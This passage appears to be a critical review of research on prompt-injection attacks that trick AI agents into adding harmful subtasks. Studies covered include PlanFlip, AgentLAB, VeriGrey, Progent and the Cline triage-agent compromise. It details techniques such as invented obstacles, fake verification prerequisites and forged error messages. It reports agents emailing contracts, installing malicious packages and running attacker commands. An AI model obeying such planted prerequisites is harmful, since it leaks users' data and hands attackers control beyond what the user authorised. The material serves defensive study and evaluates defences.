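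Write access doesn't guarantee much influence over how an agent does its work. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026) reports tests on 36 coding tasks with memory files that either presented removing safety checks as good practice or simply demanded it. The agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and OpenCode with two other models. The files changed the share of secure solutions by between −8 and +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern. The difference from the installation test may be partly because these files tried to corrupt the user's task rather than add a separate one. An agent can run an installation command without changing anything else it does, but leaving out safety checks goes against habits that affect every line it writes.

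### Planting text in the planner's input

Anyone who can write a document that the planner will read can try the second route. Wang (2026), in *PlanFlip*, tested it on a system with a planner, an executor that uses simulated tools, and a critic that labels the result aligned, drifted or unsafe. The same model played all three parts. Before the planner wrote anything, the attacker's text was added to its input, disguised as a retrieved document or a tool's output. There were four types of attack:

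- *Goal substitution* claims that the user has clarified the request and really wants something else.
- *Priority inversion* reports a mandatory requirement that has to be the first step and lets the rest of the plan proceed.
- *Context pollution* supplies false facts as if they came from the organisation's own records.
- *Role confusion* announces that the planner now has a different role with different constraints.

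Goal substitution replaces the agent's goal. Priority inversion is the one that matches sub-goal injection, because it inserts a new step and keeps the others, although its name suggests a change of order. The claim in the supplier's quote that contracts must first be sent for verification also inserts a step and keeps the others.

Wang ran 3,479 episodes with nine models on four tasks: a finance report, medical information, coding help and a travel plan. GPT-5 had the highest attack success rate, 0.68, and Wang concludes from this that capability makes models more vulnerable. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B had rates near zero, although their plans changed considerably. Wang calls this a "correlated-agent blind spot" and argues that a critic built on the same model as the planner shares its bias and approves the altered plan. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, appeared to resist every attack.

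These conclusions depend heavily on how Wang measures attack success and stealth. The attack success rate is the share of attacked plans that the critic labels drifted or unsafe, and stealth is the share it labels aligned. Those are the only three labels, so the two measures always add up to 1. A chart in the paper marks high success combined with high stealth as the most dangerous region, but no model could be well inside it.

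The success rate also doesn't measure whether the attacker's step is in the plan. A high value could mean that the planner is vulnerable to the attack or that the critic is good at detecting it. GPT-5's 0.68 fits either explanation, since its critic also labelled 52% of travel plans as drifted or unsafe when there was no attack. In a further test without a critic, Wang reports a success rate of 1.00 for all nine models, even though nothing was left to label the plans, but also gives 0.15 for some attacks on DeepSeek-R1 under the same conditions.

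### Measuring how far a plan has changed

A second measure, StepShift, compares the clean plan with the attacked plan without relying on the critic. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one plan into the other (the edit distance), divided by the length of the longer plan.

Wang equates StepShift with another quantity, the share of positions at which the two plans differ, and uses it to argue that a single injection can corrupt every subtask at once. The two aren't equal. Take the office assistant's plan (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄) and insert the attacker's step a at the front:

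(a, s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄)

A position-by-position comparison gives a score of 1, because each of the user's steps has moved along by one and no position matches. StepShift divides the edit distance, which is one insertion, by the five steps in the longer plan, giving 1/5 = 0.2. The lower score describes the attack better because all four of the user's steps are still there.

StepShift also needs a baseline, because a model rarely writes the same plan when asked twice. The main results omit this baseline, but the detailed tables include clean runs. The figures below are averages across the four tasks, comparing clean runs with priority inversion, the attack that adds a step.

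| Model | StepShift, clean | StepShift, attacked | Flagged by critic, clean | Flagged by critic, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 18% | 67% |
| o1 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.23 | 0.67 | 2% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0% | 0% |

For the first four models, the attack changed the plans more than they varied between clean runs. The difference was large for GPT-4o and Llama and modest for GPT-5 and o1, and it sometimes disappeared on individual tasks. For example, StepShift for o1's finance reports was 0.54 in clean runs and 0.47 under attack.

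The attacked values are also much higher than the 0.2 that one inserted step would produce in a four-step plan. The planners may have rewritten the rest of the plan around the new step, or StepShift may count a reworded step as a different one. The variation between clean runs makes the second explanation likely for at least part of the change. It is therefore unclear whether the user's steps stayed in the plan, and so whether the attack added a subtask or replaced the goal.

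DeepSeek-R1's zeros are odd because its plans didn't vary on any of the four tasks, even between clean runs. Wang attributes this to the model's explicit reasoning, but o1 also reasons at length and its plans changed. A technical fault, such as software that recorded the same empty plan every time, would produce the same zeros.

### Whether a shared model blinds the critic

To check that the changes in GPT-4o's and Llama's plans were more than rewording, Wang had two other judges rate 200 episodes from 0 to 1 for alignment with the user's goal. Clean plans scored 1.00, while attacked plans that the critic had labelled aligned scored 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.68 for Llama. The judges therefore found a real difference that the critic had not flagged.

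The judges were DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. Wang describes both as independent of the systems under attack, but Llama was one of those systems. This overlap is a bigger problem for the theory than for the ratings, because both judges marked down the attacked Llama plans. Llama detected as a judge what it had missed as a critic, so sharing a model with the planner can't be the whole reason the critic missed it.

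Another of Wang's own results supports the same conclusion. According to the results table, when Llama was prompted to critique its own plan, it caught goal substitution in every case and priority inversion in 85% of cases. The paper's text gives this method's detection rate as 0.00 for both GPT-4o and Llama, but in the table it is close to zero only for GPT-4o.

The difference could come from the answers that the critic and the judge were allowed to give. A critic that can only choose between aligned, drifted and unsafe may reasonably label a plan with one extra step aligned, while a judge scoring from 0 to 1 can take off a few tenths for that step. If so, asking for a justification of each step would help more than changing the critic's model.

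Detection also varied by task. Under priority inversion, Qwen-Plus's critic flagged every finance plan but none of the coding plans, even though the coding plans had also changed. The inserted steps differed between tasks, so the difference in detection may reflect how ordinary each step looked in its setting.

### Two defences without a false-alarm rate

Wang proposes two ways to detect altered plans. GoalAnchorCheck has a model score how well each subtask matches the user's goal, and flags the plan if the average score falls below 0.4. CrossAgentConsensus has a different model write a plan for the same goal without the injected text, and flags the original plan if the normalised edit distance between the two plans is above 0.4.

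Neither threshold is well suited to detecting a single added step. If the assistant's four proper steps score 0.9 each and the added step, emailing the contracts, scores 0, the average is 0.72 and the plan passes. The same plan is at an edit distance of 0.2 from a clean version, so it would also pass the second check if the other model wrote the same four steps. The other model probably wouldn't, and the check might then flag the plan for its wording.

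Under priority inversion, at least one of the two defences flagged 91% of GPT-4o's plans and all of Qwen-Plus's. But Wang ran the defences only on attacked episodes, where a program that flagged every plan would score 100%, and doesn't report how often the defences flag clean plans.

Something close to that seems to have happened with DeepSeek-R1. CrossAgentConsensus flagged all of the model's attacked plans, but StepShift shows no difference between those plans and the clean ones, so the check would presumably flag the clean plans too. Wang counts this as perfect detection and includes it in a claim that the combined defences beat three simpler methods in 15 of 16 comparisons. In the results table, the combined defences win 11, tie two and lose three, and four of the wins are for DeepSeek-R1.

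The best-supported finding in *PlanFlip* is that text disguised as an ordinary document or tool result changed most models' plans by more than those plans normally vary, and that some critics approved the changed plans. The experiments don't establish that more capable models are easier to attack, that critics need to run on a different model, or that either defence is usable. Comparing a plan with one written without the untrusted text could still be useful, but the method would need to be tested on clean plans and to match steps by meaning. The attack also needs a more direct measure, such as the share of plans that contain the attacker's step and all of the user's steps.

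## Adding subtasks while the agent is working

An attacker can get an agent to add a step to its own plan, without having access to that plan. Agents revise their plans when they read something that obstructs the task, so an attacker can invent an obstacle that only the attacker's step will remove. Kokatsu (2025), in *Operating Operator*, a talk about OpenAI's browsing agent Operator, calls this "prompt inception". The attacker presents subtasks that the main task requires, or that at least relate to it, but carrying them out leaks data or leads to "rogue actions". Google Cloud uses "rogue actions" for unintended, harmful behaviour that breaks an organisation's policies, and names prompt injection as a significant cause.

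People often meet real obstacles of this kind when they browse. Someone who wants to read the news may first have to solve a CAPTCHA (a test that the visitor is human), answer a cookie notice and close a subscription offer. An agent that refused every step unrelated to the news would never reach the article. Operator had separate checks for malicious instructions on the screen, for sites irrelevant to the conversation and for sensitive sites. An invented obstacle on a relevant page can look like an ordinary part of the site, so it is hard for the first two checks to catch. Kokatsu links his demonstrations to advisories in Google's security-research repository. He expects more opportunities for such attacks as users give agents vaguer tasks and want fewer requests for confirmation.

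### An order and a prerequisite in the same quote

Suppose the supplier's quote contains a plain order to email all existing contracts to an outside address. When the office assistant chooses its next tool call, both the user's request and this order are in its context. The request requires a price, a budget figure and a free slot in the calendar. The assistant doesn't need the contracts for any of these, so it can ignore the order and still finish. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for testing agents, explains that crude injections fail because a model trained to resist attacks can recognise an instruction unrelated to the user's request.

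A more careful attacker gives the assistant a reason to look for the contracts:

1. The assistant opens the quote and finds a lower price for existing customers. It can't write an accurate comparison without knowing which price applies.
2. It adds a subtask and searches the user's files for a contract with the supplier.
3. It finds one. Under the terms in the quote, the lower price applies only after a verification service has received a copy.
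4. It emails the contract to the address in the terms.
5. It looks up the budget, writes the note and books the meeting.

The search is the bridging step. It only reads data, and the user would probably have approved it. Each new subtask addresses a problem the previous one left open, so an assistant that checks whether its next step helps with the comparison will find that it does. It would instead have to check whether anyone the user trusts wants the contract to leave the company. A cautious assistant could give both prices in the note and leave the verification to the user. That would satisfy the request, so the parent task still doesn't require the email.

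The search also changes the assistant's context. The contract was one file among many, but after the search it is open in the transcript, and the assistant refers to it as part of the job.

### A harmless request first

An early study, *Breaking ReAct Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2024), found that a small request can make an agent more likely to follow a harmful one, even if the small request is unrelated to the user's task. The idea comes from the "foot in the door" effect in psychology, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. In the study's example, a user asks an agent to fix a bug on a website. The agent reads a public bug report in which an attacker has planted a simple sum to calculate, followed by an instruction to send the administrator's login details.

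The experiments tested 510 attacks, each aimed at a single harmful action, on four models that are now outdated. A language model simulated the tools' responses. Without a harmless request, the attacks succeeded in 41.9% of valid runs on average. Adding one raised the average to 76.4% across eight types of request, such as setting a timer or checking the weather. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 9.3% to 54.1%. These rates exclude runs in which the agent produced malformed output, which happened more often without the harmless request. Counting those runs as failures changes the averages to about 27% and 69%, so excluding them made the effect look smaller.

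Nakash and colleagues attribute the effect to the "thoughts" that a ReAct agent writes between actions. They argue that the agent judges safety mainly while it writes a thought, and rarely reconsiders an action once the thought includes it. To test this, they wrote the first thought themselves. When it mentioned only the harmless request, the harmful action followed in 93.0% of runs on average. When it mentioned both requests, the rate was above 95% on every model. Some agents expressed doubts in a thought but still carried out the action.

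The explanation doesn't fit every result well. In attacks without a harmless request, a planted thought that included the harmful action raised Llama-3.1's rate only from 70.5% to 77.6%. Whether the agent can carry out the first request also seems to matter. When that request required a tool the agent didn't have, average success was 47.0%, and the two Llama models resisted slightly better than with no harmless request. The 15-point gain that Nakash and colleagues emphasise for missing tools comes from the calculator, the most effective of the eight on average.

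They also tried interrupting the agent after each thought that followed a tool result. Telling the agent to reflect on its own safety made little difference. Using a second model to check whether the intended action was safe cut the success rate on GPT-4o-mini from 65.5% to 2.0%, but it also flagged 16% of 1,000 harmless thoughts. A narrower version that checked only for signs of hesitation raised no false alarms, but the success rate was still 62.0%.

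In the supplier example, the search for a contract is both a small first step and a relevant one. Nakash and colleagues show that a small first step can be enough on older ReAct agents, even if it isn't relevant. They counted only the attacker's tool call, so their results don't show how often the agent also fixed the user's bug.

### Making the attacker's step look necessary

Later attacks relied on making the injected task seem relevant to the user's. In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) used what they call task-aligned injection against web agents, placing the attacker's text in comments, reviews and advertisements. Zhang and colleagues automated the idea in a test where a language model rewrites an injection until the attacker's task appears essential to the user's. They call this context bridging.

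The rewriting model receives the attacker's aim, the previous version that failed, the tool calls the agent made in response and a guess at the user's task. If the agent never left its original task, the new version needs a stronger connection to that task. If the agent started the attacker's task but couldn't finish it, the new version needs clearer directions. The software also keeps failed versions that led the agent to use tools in a new order, since these may be partway to a successful attack. This borrows from fuzzing, which finds software faults by repeatedly altering a program's inputs and keeping the alterations that produce new behaviour.

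Zhang and colleagues tested the method on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, running the agent up to 100 times for each user task. An attacker's task counts as completed if it worked in at least one of those runs, so the rates below, all for GPT-4.1, are higher than the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

| Method | Attacker's tasks completed at least once |
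|---|---|
| Full method | 70.7% |
| Without feedback from tool calls | 59.6% |
| Without context bridging | 44.0% |
| Random rewriting, with neither | 37.7% |

This is the clearest evidence that the bridge itself matters, because the second and third rows each remove only one part of the method. Bridging helped at every level of difficulty. Feedback mattered most for hard tasks, where the rate fell from 43.3% to 21.6% without it. The full method also beat random rewriting by 10.6 percentage points on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 14.1 on Qwen-3.

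The attack often kept the agent from completing the user's task, though. On a random third of the benchmark, GPT-4.1 completed that task in 85.0% of runs without an attack, 69.6% under random rewriting and 42.2% under the full method. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often both tasks succeeded in the same run. Given the drop, some of their successful attacks probably came closer to replacing the user's task than adding to it, even though the injected text presents the attacker's step as part of that task.

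They also attacked Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash. The user wanted a bug fixed and then a security scan of the new code, and the attacker controlled the scanning tool. The agent ignored a standard injection in the tool's result that simply told it to read a secret file, but it complied when a new version made reading the file look necessary for the bug fix. The full method achieved nine of the ten attack goals, and random rewriting achieved six. The full method failed to get the agent to schedule a recurring download because the agent first had to install the scheduling program, and none of the injections led it to do so.

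### AgentLAB's test of bridging steps and changed goals

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLAB*, compare bridging steps with an attack that shifts the agent's goal. Their benchmark has 644 cases in 28 simulated environments. In the attack they call task injection, the attacker wants the agent to carry out the attacker's task alongside the user's. To do this, the attacker devises intermediate tool calls that connect the calls the user's task needs to the calls that serve the attacker. For example, if the user wants a calendar event and the attacker wants an email sent, a search of the mailbox can link the two. Searches work well for this because an agent will readily accept that it needs more information.

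The attack takes up to five rounds. GPT-5.1 writes one text to prompt the intermediate calls and another to prompt the harmful ones, then the software runs the target agent. If the agent doesn't complete the intermediate calls, GPT-5.1 rewrites the first text. If it completes them but not the harmful ones, GPT-5.1 rewrites the second. The attacker sees all the agent's tool calls and its reasoning. A supplier who emails a quote would see neither, but could practise on a separate copy of the same agent.

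Objective drifting works by exposing the agent to slanted text over many steps. In Jiang and colleagues' example, a shopping agent has instructions to keep costs down, and the user wants a quick-drying T-shirt for less than $70. The agent buys one for $13.71 on clean pages, but pays $49.99 when the pages contain added text promoting premium products. The purchase is still within the user's limit, and the attack adds no step. If the parent task includes keeping costs down, the attacker has replaced part of the goal. Otherwise, this looks more like a corrupted task.

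The table shows how often each attack succeeded. The one-shot attack is a single message telling the agent to put the attacker's task first.

| Agent's model | One-shot attack | Task injection | Objective drifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 81.9% | 93.1% | 92.2% |
| Llama-3.1 | 50.7% | 86.8% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% | 73.7% |
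| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.3% |

Almost all the task-injection rates correspond to whole numbers out of 144, which suggests that there were 144 cases. (Jiang and colleagues also print 86.6% for Llama, but only 86.8% fits.) If so, bridging raised the number of successful attacks on GPT-5.1 from 3 to 31, but on Gemini only from the one-shot attack's 59 to 62. More rounds helped on the two models for which Jiang and colleagues show the trend. The success rate on Qwen-3 levelled off at about 90% by the third round, and the rate on GPT-4o reached about 80% by the fifth.

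The first two columns differ in more than bridging. The one-shot message is fixed, while the other attack adapts to the agent and can plant text in several places. In the published example, the user asks the agent to read a web page. Text on the page sends the agent to look for two reference codes, one in a colleague's inbox and one on a second website. The second website then displays an invented error, and the supposed fix is to add and remove people on the team's Slack workspace. The planted text also imitates messages from the user and the system. Ye and colleagues' experiments with forged reasoning showed that this trick can work without a bridge. VeriGrey's ablation removes only bridging, so it is better evidence of the bridge's effect.

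GPT-5.1 resisted most added tasks but usually drifted, while Gemini 3 Flash rarely drifted but carried out the attacker's task in 43.1% of cases. This may be because the two attacks call for different judgements. A model can learn to refuse to send an unauthorised email, whereas buying a more expensive T-shirt is harmless. The attacks also used different tasks and numbers of rounds, so the two columns are only roughly comparable.

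AgentLAB has three other attacks. In intent hijacking and tool chaining, the user is the attacker, so neither is sub-goal injection. Intent hijacking persuades the agent over several messages, and its success rate ranged from 27.2% on Claude to 78.1% on Qwen-3. Tool chaining requests a series of calls that each look harmless, and it succeeded in at least 73.3% of cases on every model. Memory poisoning plants false preferences that the agent stores and later acts on. Its success rate ranged from 34.6% on Llama to 67.3% on Gemini. It was 38.8% on Claude, even though task injection never succeeded on that model.

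Jiang and colleagues also give each model an overall rate, and they cite GPT-5.1's rate of 69.9% as evidence that frontier models are highly vulnerable. But the mean of GPT-5.1's five rates is 60.2%, while the other five models' overall rates match their means. Correcting the figure moves GPT-5.1 from slightly above Llama-3.1 (66.5%) to below it.

### Reminding the agent of its task

Repeating the user's request should help against an injection that makes the agent lose track of it, but may do little if the agent accepts the attacker's step as a way to finish the user's task. The results for AgentLAB's two defences are mostly consistent with this. One defence repeats the user's prompt in every round, and the other uses a small language model trained to detect malicious instructions in tool results.

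| Agent's model | Task injection, prompt repeated | Task injection, detector | Drifting, prompt repeated | Drifting, detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 95.1% | 6.9% | 69.0% | 25.3% |
| Llama-3.1 | 68.1% | 35.4% | 37.9% | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o | 66.7% | 12.7% | 51.7% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.9% | 13.8% | 10.3% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.8% | 2.8% | 31.0% | 7.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.3% |

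Repeating the prompt barely changed the task-injection rate on GPT-5.1 and slightly raised it on Qwen-3, but it cut drifting from 73.7% to 31.0% on GPT-5.1 and from 92.2% to 69.0% on Qwen-3. On Llama, GPT-4o and Gemini, it reduced task injection by between 17% and 26% in relative terms, but reduced drifting by more on each model.

The contrast was sharper in VeriGrey's tests on GPT-4.1, where repeating the user's prompt after each tool call cut the success of random rewriting from 41.2% to 17.4% but that of the full method, which includes bridging, only from 69.7% to 65.2%. In the supplier example, a reminder to compare the quote with the budget gives the assistant no reason to skip the contract check, because the check seems to determine the price. Marking tool results as data and warning the model to ignore any instructions in them was no more useful, leaving the full method's success at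 67.6%.

The detector worked much better. It cut task injection by 59% on Llama and by 93% on Qwen-3, with the other vulnerable models in between. Jiang and colleagues conclude that defences designed for one-shot attacks are difficult to adapt to long ones. Their figures support this for the repeated prompt, but the detector's results justify more optimism about task injection. The detector was less consistent against other attacks. It did not reduce drifting on Gemini or Claude, and it reduced memory poisoning on Claude only from 38.8% to 32.7%.

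A detector may still be too disruptive to use. AgentLAB's results don't include how often agents completed ordinary tasks with the detector on. Zhang and colleagues tested a similar detector, which stopped the agent whenever it flagged a tool result, and found that completed user tasks fell from 85.0% to 50.4% even with no attack. Their attack also completed 21.6% of the attacker's tasks at least once despite the detector, more than AgentLAB's rates for most models would suggest.

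Restricting the agent's tools was a better compromise in VeriGrey's tests. Before reading any outside text, the model lists the tools it needs, and the software blocks all others. This lowered the full method's success rate to 17.4%, and the agent still completed 81.7% of user tasks when not under attack. The office assistant's four original steps don't require email, so such a filter would block the contract email no matter how persuasive the quote was. On Gemini CLI, a tool filter reduced the number of successful attack goals from nine to five.

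AgentLAB tested two defences against attacks by users, a safety reminder and Llama Guard, which is a classifier for hostile prompts. On Claude, the reminder cut intent hijacking from 27.2% to 6.9%, but tool chaining only from 73.3% to 57.9%. Llama Guard's results were almost the reverse. On Qwen-3, it halved tool chaining from 96.3% to 48.2% but left intent hijacking at 73.3%.

### Model capability and resistance

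AgentLAB's ranking conflicts with the claim in *PlanFlip* that more capable models are more vulnerable. In AgentLAB, GPT-4o carried out the added task almost four times as often as GPT-5.1.

Most of the conflict probably comes from the different measurements. AgentLAB counts the attacker's tasks that the agent completed, while Wang's success rate counts the plans that the critic flagged. StepShift, which doesn't depend on the critic, agrees better with AgentLAB, because inserting a step raised StepShift more for GPT-4o than for GPT-5. The two studies also tested different model versions and attacked at different stages of the agent's work.

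AgentLAB doesn't show that capability itself protects an agent. Newer models have usually had more training against prompt injection, and six models are too few to separate the effect of that training from the effect of general ability. GPT-5.1 also drifted more often than the older Llama-3.1.

Claude's zero in AgentLAB should also be interpreted with caution. Zhang and colleagues tested the personal assistant OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.6, a later model than the one in AgentLAB. They took ten malicious skills (downloadable packages of instructions and code) from OpenClaw's public archive, and only one worked in its original form. After software rewrote the skills, nine worked on Opus 4.6, eight on GPT-5.2 and all ten on Kimi-K2.5. The software had up to 20 attempts at each skill and needed to succeed only once. Agents also expect to take instructions from skills, whereas AgentLAB put its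 text in tool results.

With one of these skills, OpenClaw's response depended on how a prerequisite was presented. The original skill listed a malicious package as a requirement, and OpenClaw stopped when it found that the package was missing. The rewritten skill presented installing the package as the first step of normal use, and OpenClaw downloaded and ran it. In another case, the rewritten skill said that the process needed no manual intervention. OpenClaw identified a likely attack but kept running commands without waiting for the user, and eventually ran the attacker's commands.

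## How the added subtask uses the permissions of the user's task

An agent that accepts an added subtask can usually carry it out without asking for more access, because the user or operator grants permissions to the agent, or to a whole session, before work begins. When the agent makes a tool call, the software typically checks only whether the session may use that tool, not which subtask the call belongs to or who first suggested that subtask. If the office assistant emails the contracts, the mail server receives an ordinary request from the user's account.

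### The confused deputy

This problem is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. The compiler kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there, including the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

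The user had no right to change that file. The compiler did, but only because it needed to store statistics. Hardy traces the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, with no way to tell the operating system which one it was using for a given file.

Hardy found no good fix based on checking names. Users had legitimate reasons to send output to other directories, and banning output to the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. Engineers then added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The user would have to pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing records would have no capability for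 them. According to GNU's website, the problem can arise when designation and authorisation are separate.

In the supplier example, the quote designates the contracts and the outside address, and the user's session supplies the authorisation. Capabilities are harder to apply here because users often want an agent to act on names it finds in documents. A user might well ask the assistant to invite whichever contact the quote lists, so the software can't ignore every address a stranger supplied.

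### What the task needs and what the session allows

Suppose the office assistant's session includes the five tools below, and the user has said where to find the quote and the budget.

| Tool | Use in the four original steps | Use in an added subtask |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | Open the quote and the budget | Open existing contracts |
| Search files | None | Find the contracts |
| Create a calendar event | Book the meeting and attach the note | Attach a contract and invite an outsider |
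| Read email | None | Collect correspondence with other suppliers |
| Send email | None | Send the contracts to the outside address |

The attacker's step can use any tool call the session permits, whether or not the user's task needs it. Under the principle of least privilege, the session should permit only the calls the task needs, which would remove the search tool and both email tools.

The contracts can still leak if the software defines N by tool name alone. The assistant could open a contract if it knew or guessed the file's location, then attach it to an invitation for an outsider. A stricter definition would include the tools' arguments, so that the assistant could read only the two named files and invite only the user's colleagues.

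An approval that covers a whole task has the same weakness as a permission that covers a whole session. If the user had also asked the assistant to email the finished note to a manager, and had approved email for the task, that approval would also cover the message to the supplier's address. Approving each call separately would prevent this, but would remove much of the reason for using an agent.

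### Progent and least privilege for each task

In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) try to limit an agent's permissions to what the current task needs, without asking the user about every call. Their software intercepts each tool call and checks it against a policy, a list of rules. A rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments, and allows or forbids the calls that match. The software blocks any call that matches no rule, then reminds the agent of the user's task so that it can continue.

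A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent reads anything else. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks in an email from Alice:

1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack. The model proposes rules for reading email, looking up the Slack account and posting to Slack.
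3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model limits posting to that name.
4. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. No rule allows the agent to send email, so the software blocks the call.
5. The agent posts the summary.

Without Progent, the agent would have forwarded the inbox and then posted the summary, which makes this a clear case of an added subtask.

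The second step is the risky one because the new rules depend on what the agent has read. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. An update from P to P′ is a narrowing if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), and an expansion otherwise. Replacing one permitted recipient with another is an expansion, because the new policy allows a call that the old one didn't. An SMT solver, a program that tests whether logical conditions can all be true at once, compares the two policies. Narrowings take effect automatically, while expansions need approval.

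Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can therefore shrink but not grow. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement. It holds even if injected text manipulates the model that writes the updates.

On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents, it cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. However, every expansion in these runs was approved automatically, to represent a careless user. The results therefore measure how well a language model writes policies, and provide little evidence about the guarantee.

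Other settings on AgentDojo come closer to testing it. When the first policy was kept throughout, 2.5% of attacks succeeded, and none succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have little to read.

Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used attack tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of legitimate tools and seemed closely related to the user's task. Shi and colleagues doubt that even a person could identify them without knowing in advance which tools to trust. A bridging step is designed to create this kind of resemblance, so Progent may do worse against it than these averages suggest. ASB's injections come from five templates, while the simpler tool filter in Zhang and colleagues' tests still let some attacks through when the attacker could keep rewriting the injection.

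*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that hostile tool results could lead the update step to relax those policies. The solver protects against such relaxation only if someone rejects the harmful expansion. In the supplier example, the request would be for permission to email one outside address for contract verification, and a busy user might approve it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that mistaken approvals weaken the protection.

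They also exclude attacks that stay within the task's own permissions, such as persuading an agent to choose the attacker's product from several valid options. If the user had asked the assistant to pay the supplier, a changed account number would pass unless the policy already specified the right account.

The software could narrow permissions further by granting them for one subtask at a time. The assistant could open the quote in step 1 and the budget in step 2, but couldn't use the calendar until step 4. This only works if the attacker can't choose the subtasks. If the software reads the current plan and grants whatever each step needs, an attacker's step to send contracts for verification will get permission to send email. Permissions have to come from the user's request or from a person's approval.

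### Passing the subtask to another agent

In some systems, an orchestrator receives the user's request and gives parts of it to sub-agents, each with its own tools. This seems to separate permissions, because the sub-agent that opens the supplier's quote may have no email tool.

The orchestrator can undo the separation. If the reading agent's summary repeats the supplier's claim about verification, the orchestrator may accept it as a result from its own agent and tell the mail agent to send the contracts. The mail agent hasn't seen the quote and receives a routine instruction from its usual source, so it can't tell that the requirement came from the supplier unless the software labels the text with its source.

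*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes this as a confused deputy problem in which sub-agents pass on the attacker's request and so hide where it came from. The attack targets the status reports and error messages that the orchestrator uses to decide which agent should act next. In a simple version, the user asks to see a file whose contents imitate an error message saying that the file will open only if it is run as a program. The file agent passes this message on, the orchestrator sends the file to an agent that runs code, and the code gives the attacker control of the user's computer.

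The tests covered five orchestrators from three frameworks, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini 1.5 models, all now outdated. When the attack came from a web page, the reported average success rate ranged from 45% to 64% across orchestrators. Three older types of injection succeeded at most 1% of the time.

For the three orchestrators in the AutoGen framework, the paper's results for individual models average 67%, 70% and 77% for web pages and 58%, 64% and 58% for local files. Its table of averages swaps these two sets. The attack often succeeded either way, but the 64% upper limit for web pages may be too low.

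An agent's refusal didn't always protect the user. GPT-4o never ran the malicious code when the user asked for it directly, but the web-page attack succeeded in 58% to 90% of GPT-4o runs, depending on the orchestrator. In one run, the coding agent refused to write the harmful code. The file agent then wrote its own version, with a warning not to run it, and the code-running agent ran it.

These experiments don't isolate the effect of delegation. A false error is an invented obstacle, which can also work on a single agent, and Triedman and colleagues don't report testing the same attack on one agent with all the tools. Shi and colleagues found that a coordinator with six sub-agents was slightly less vulnerable than single agents to AgentDojo's attacks, perhaps because the sub-agents were isolated from one another. Delegation may therefore do little to help an ordinary injection succeed, but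 make a well-disguised one harder for the last agent in the chain to recognise.

It is also unclear how many of Triedman and colleagues' successful attacks added a subtask. They define the attack as a redirection that lasts until the end of the run, which is closer to goal replacement, and they don't report how often the user also received the requested content.

In the supplier example, one policy for the whole system would be safer than a separate policy for each sub-agent, because the mail agent's policy has to allow email, while a policy based on the user's request doesn't. Shi and colleagues used a single policy in their test with six sub-agents, and it stopped more than 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

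### The Cline compromise

Cline is an open-source coding agent. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a separate AI agent to their GitHub repository to triage issues, which are bug reports and requests from users. This triage agent analysed each new issue and wrote a first response. It ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and could run shell commands, edit files and browse the web. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that anyone with a GitHub account could start the triage agent by opening an issue (adnanthekhan, 2026, *Clinejection*).

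The software put the issue's title directly into the agent's prompt. In his test title, Khan reported a tool error, claimed that a package had to be installed before triage, and told the agent to continue triaging afterwards. He ran the test on a copy of Cline's repository. The agent installed the package in every attempt, although Khan doesn't say how many he made. The installation immediately ran a script from the package, which the model had no chance to inspect.

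This is an added subtask in almost its simplest form. The permissions below could have turned it into control over Cline's releases.

| Permission | Why it was there | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Shell access for the triage agent | To investigate issues | Run any program on the machine handling the issue |
| Access to a shared cache | GitHub gives it to every automated job on the repository's main branch | Replace software packages that the nightly release job reuses |
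| Publishing tokens in the nightly release job | To publish test versions | Publish ordinary releases, which the same tokens also covered |

Cline had given the agent permission to read the repository and write to issues but not to change the code, according to *Post-mortem*, Cline's account of the incident (Rizwan, 2026). The shared cache offered a way around that restriction. Rizwan concludes that giving a model shell access while it processes untrusted input is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

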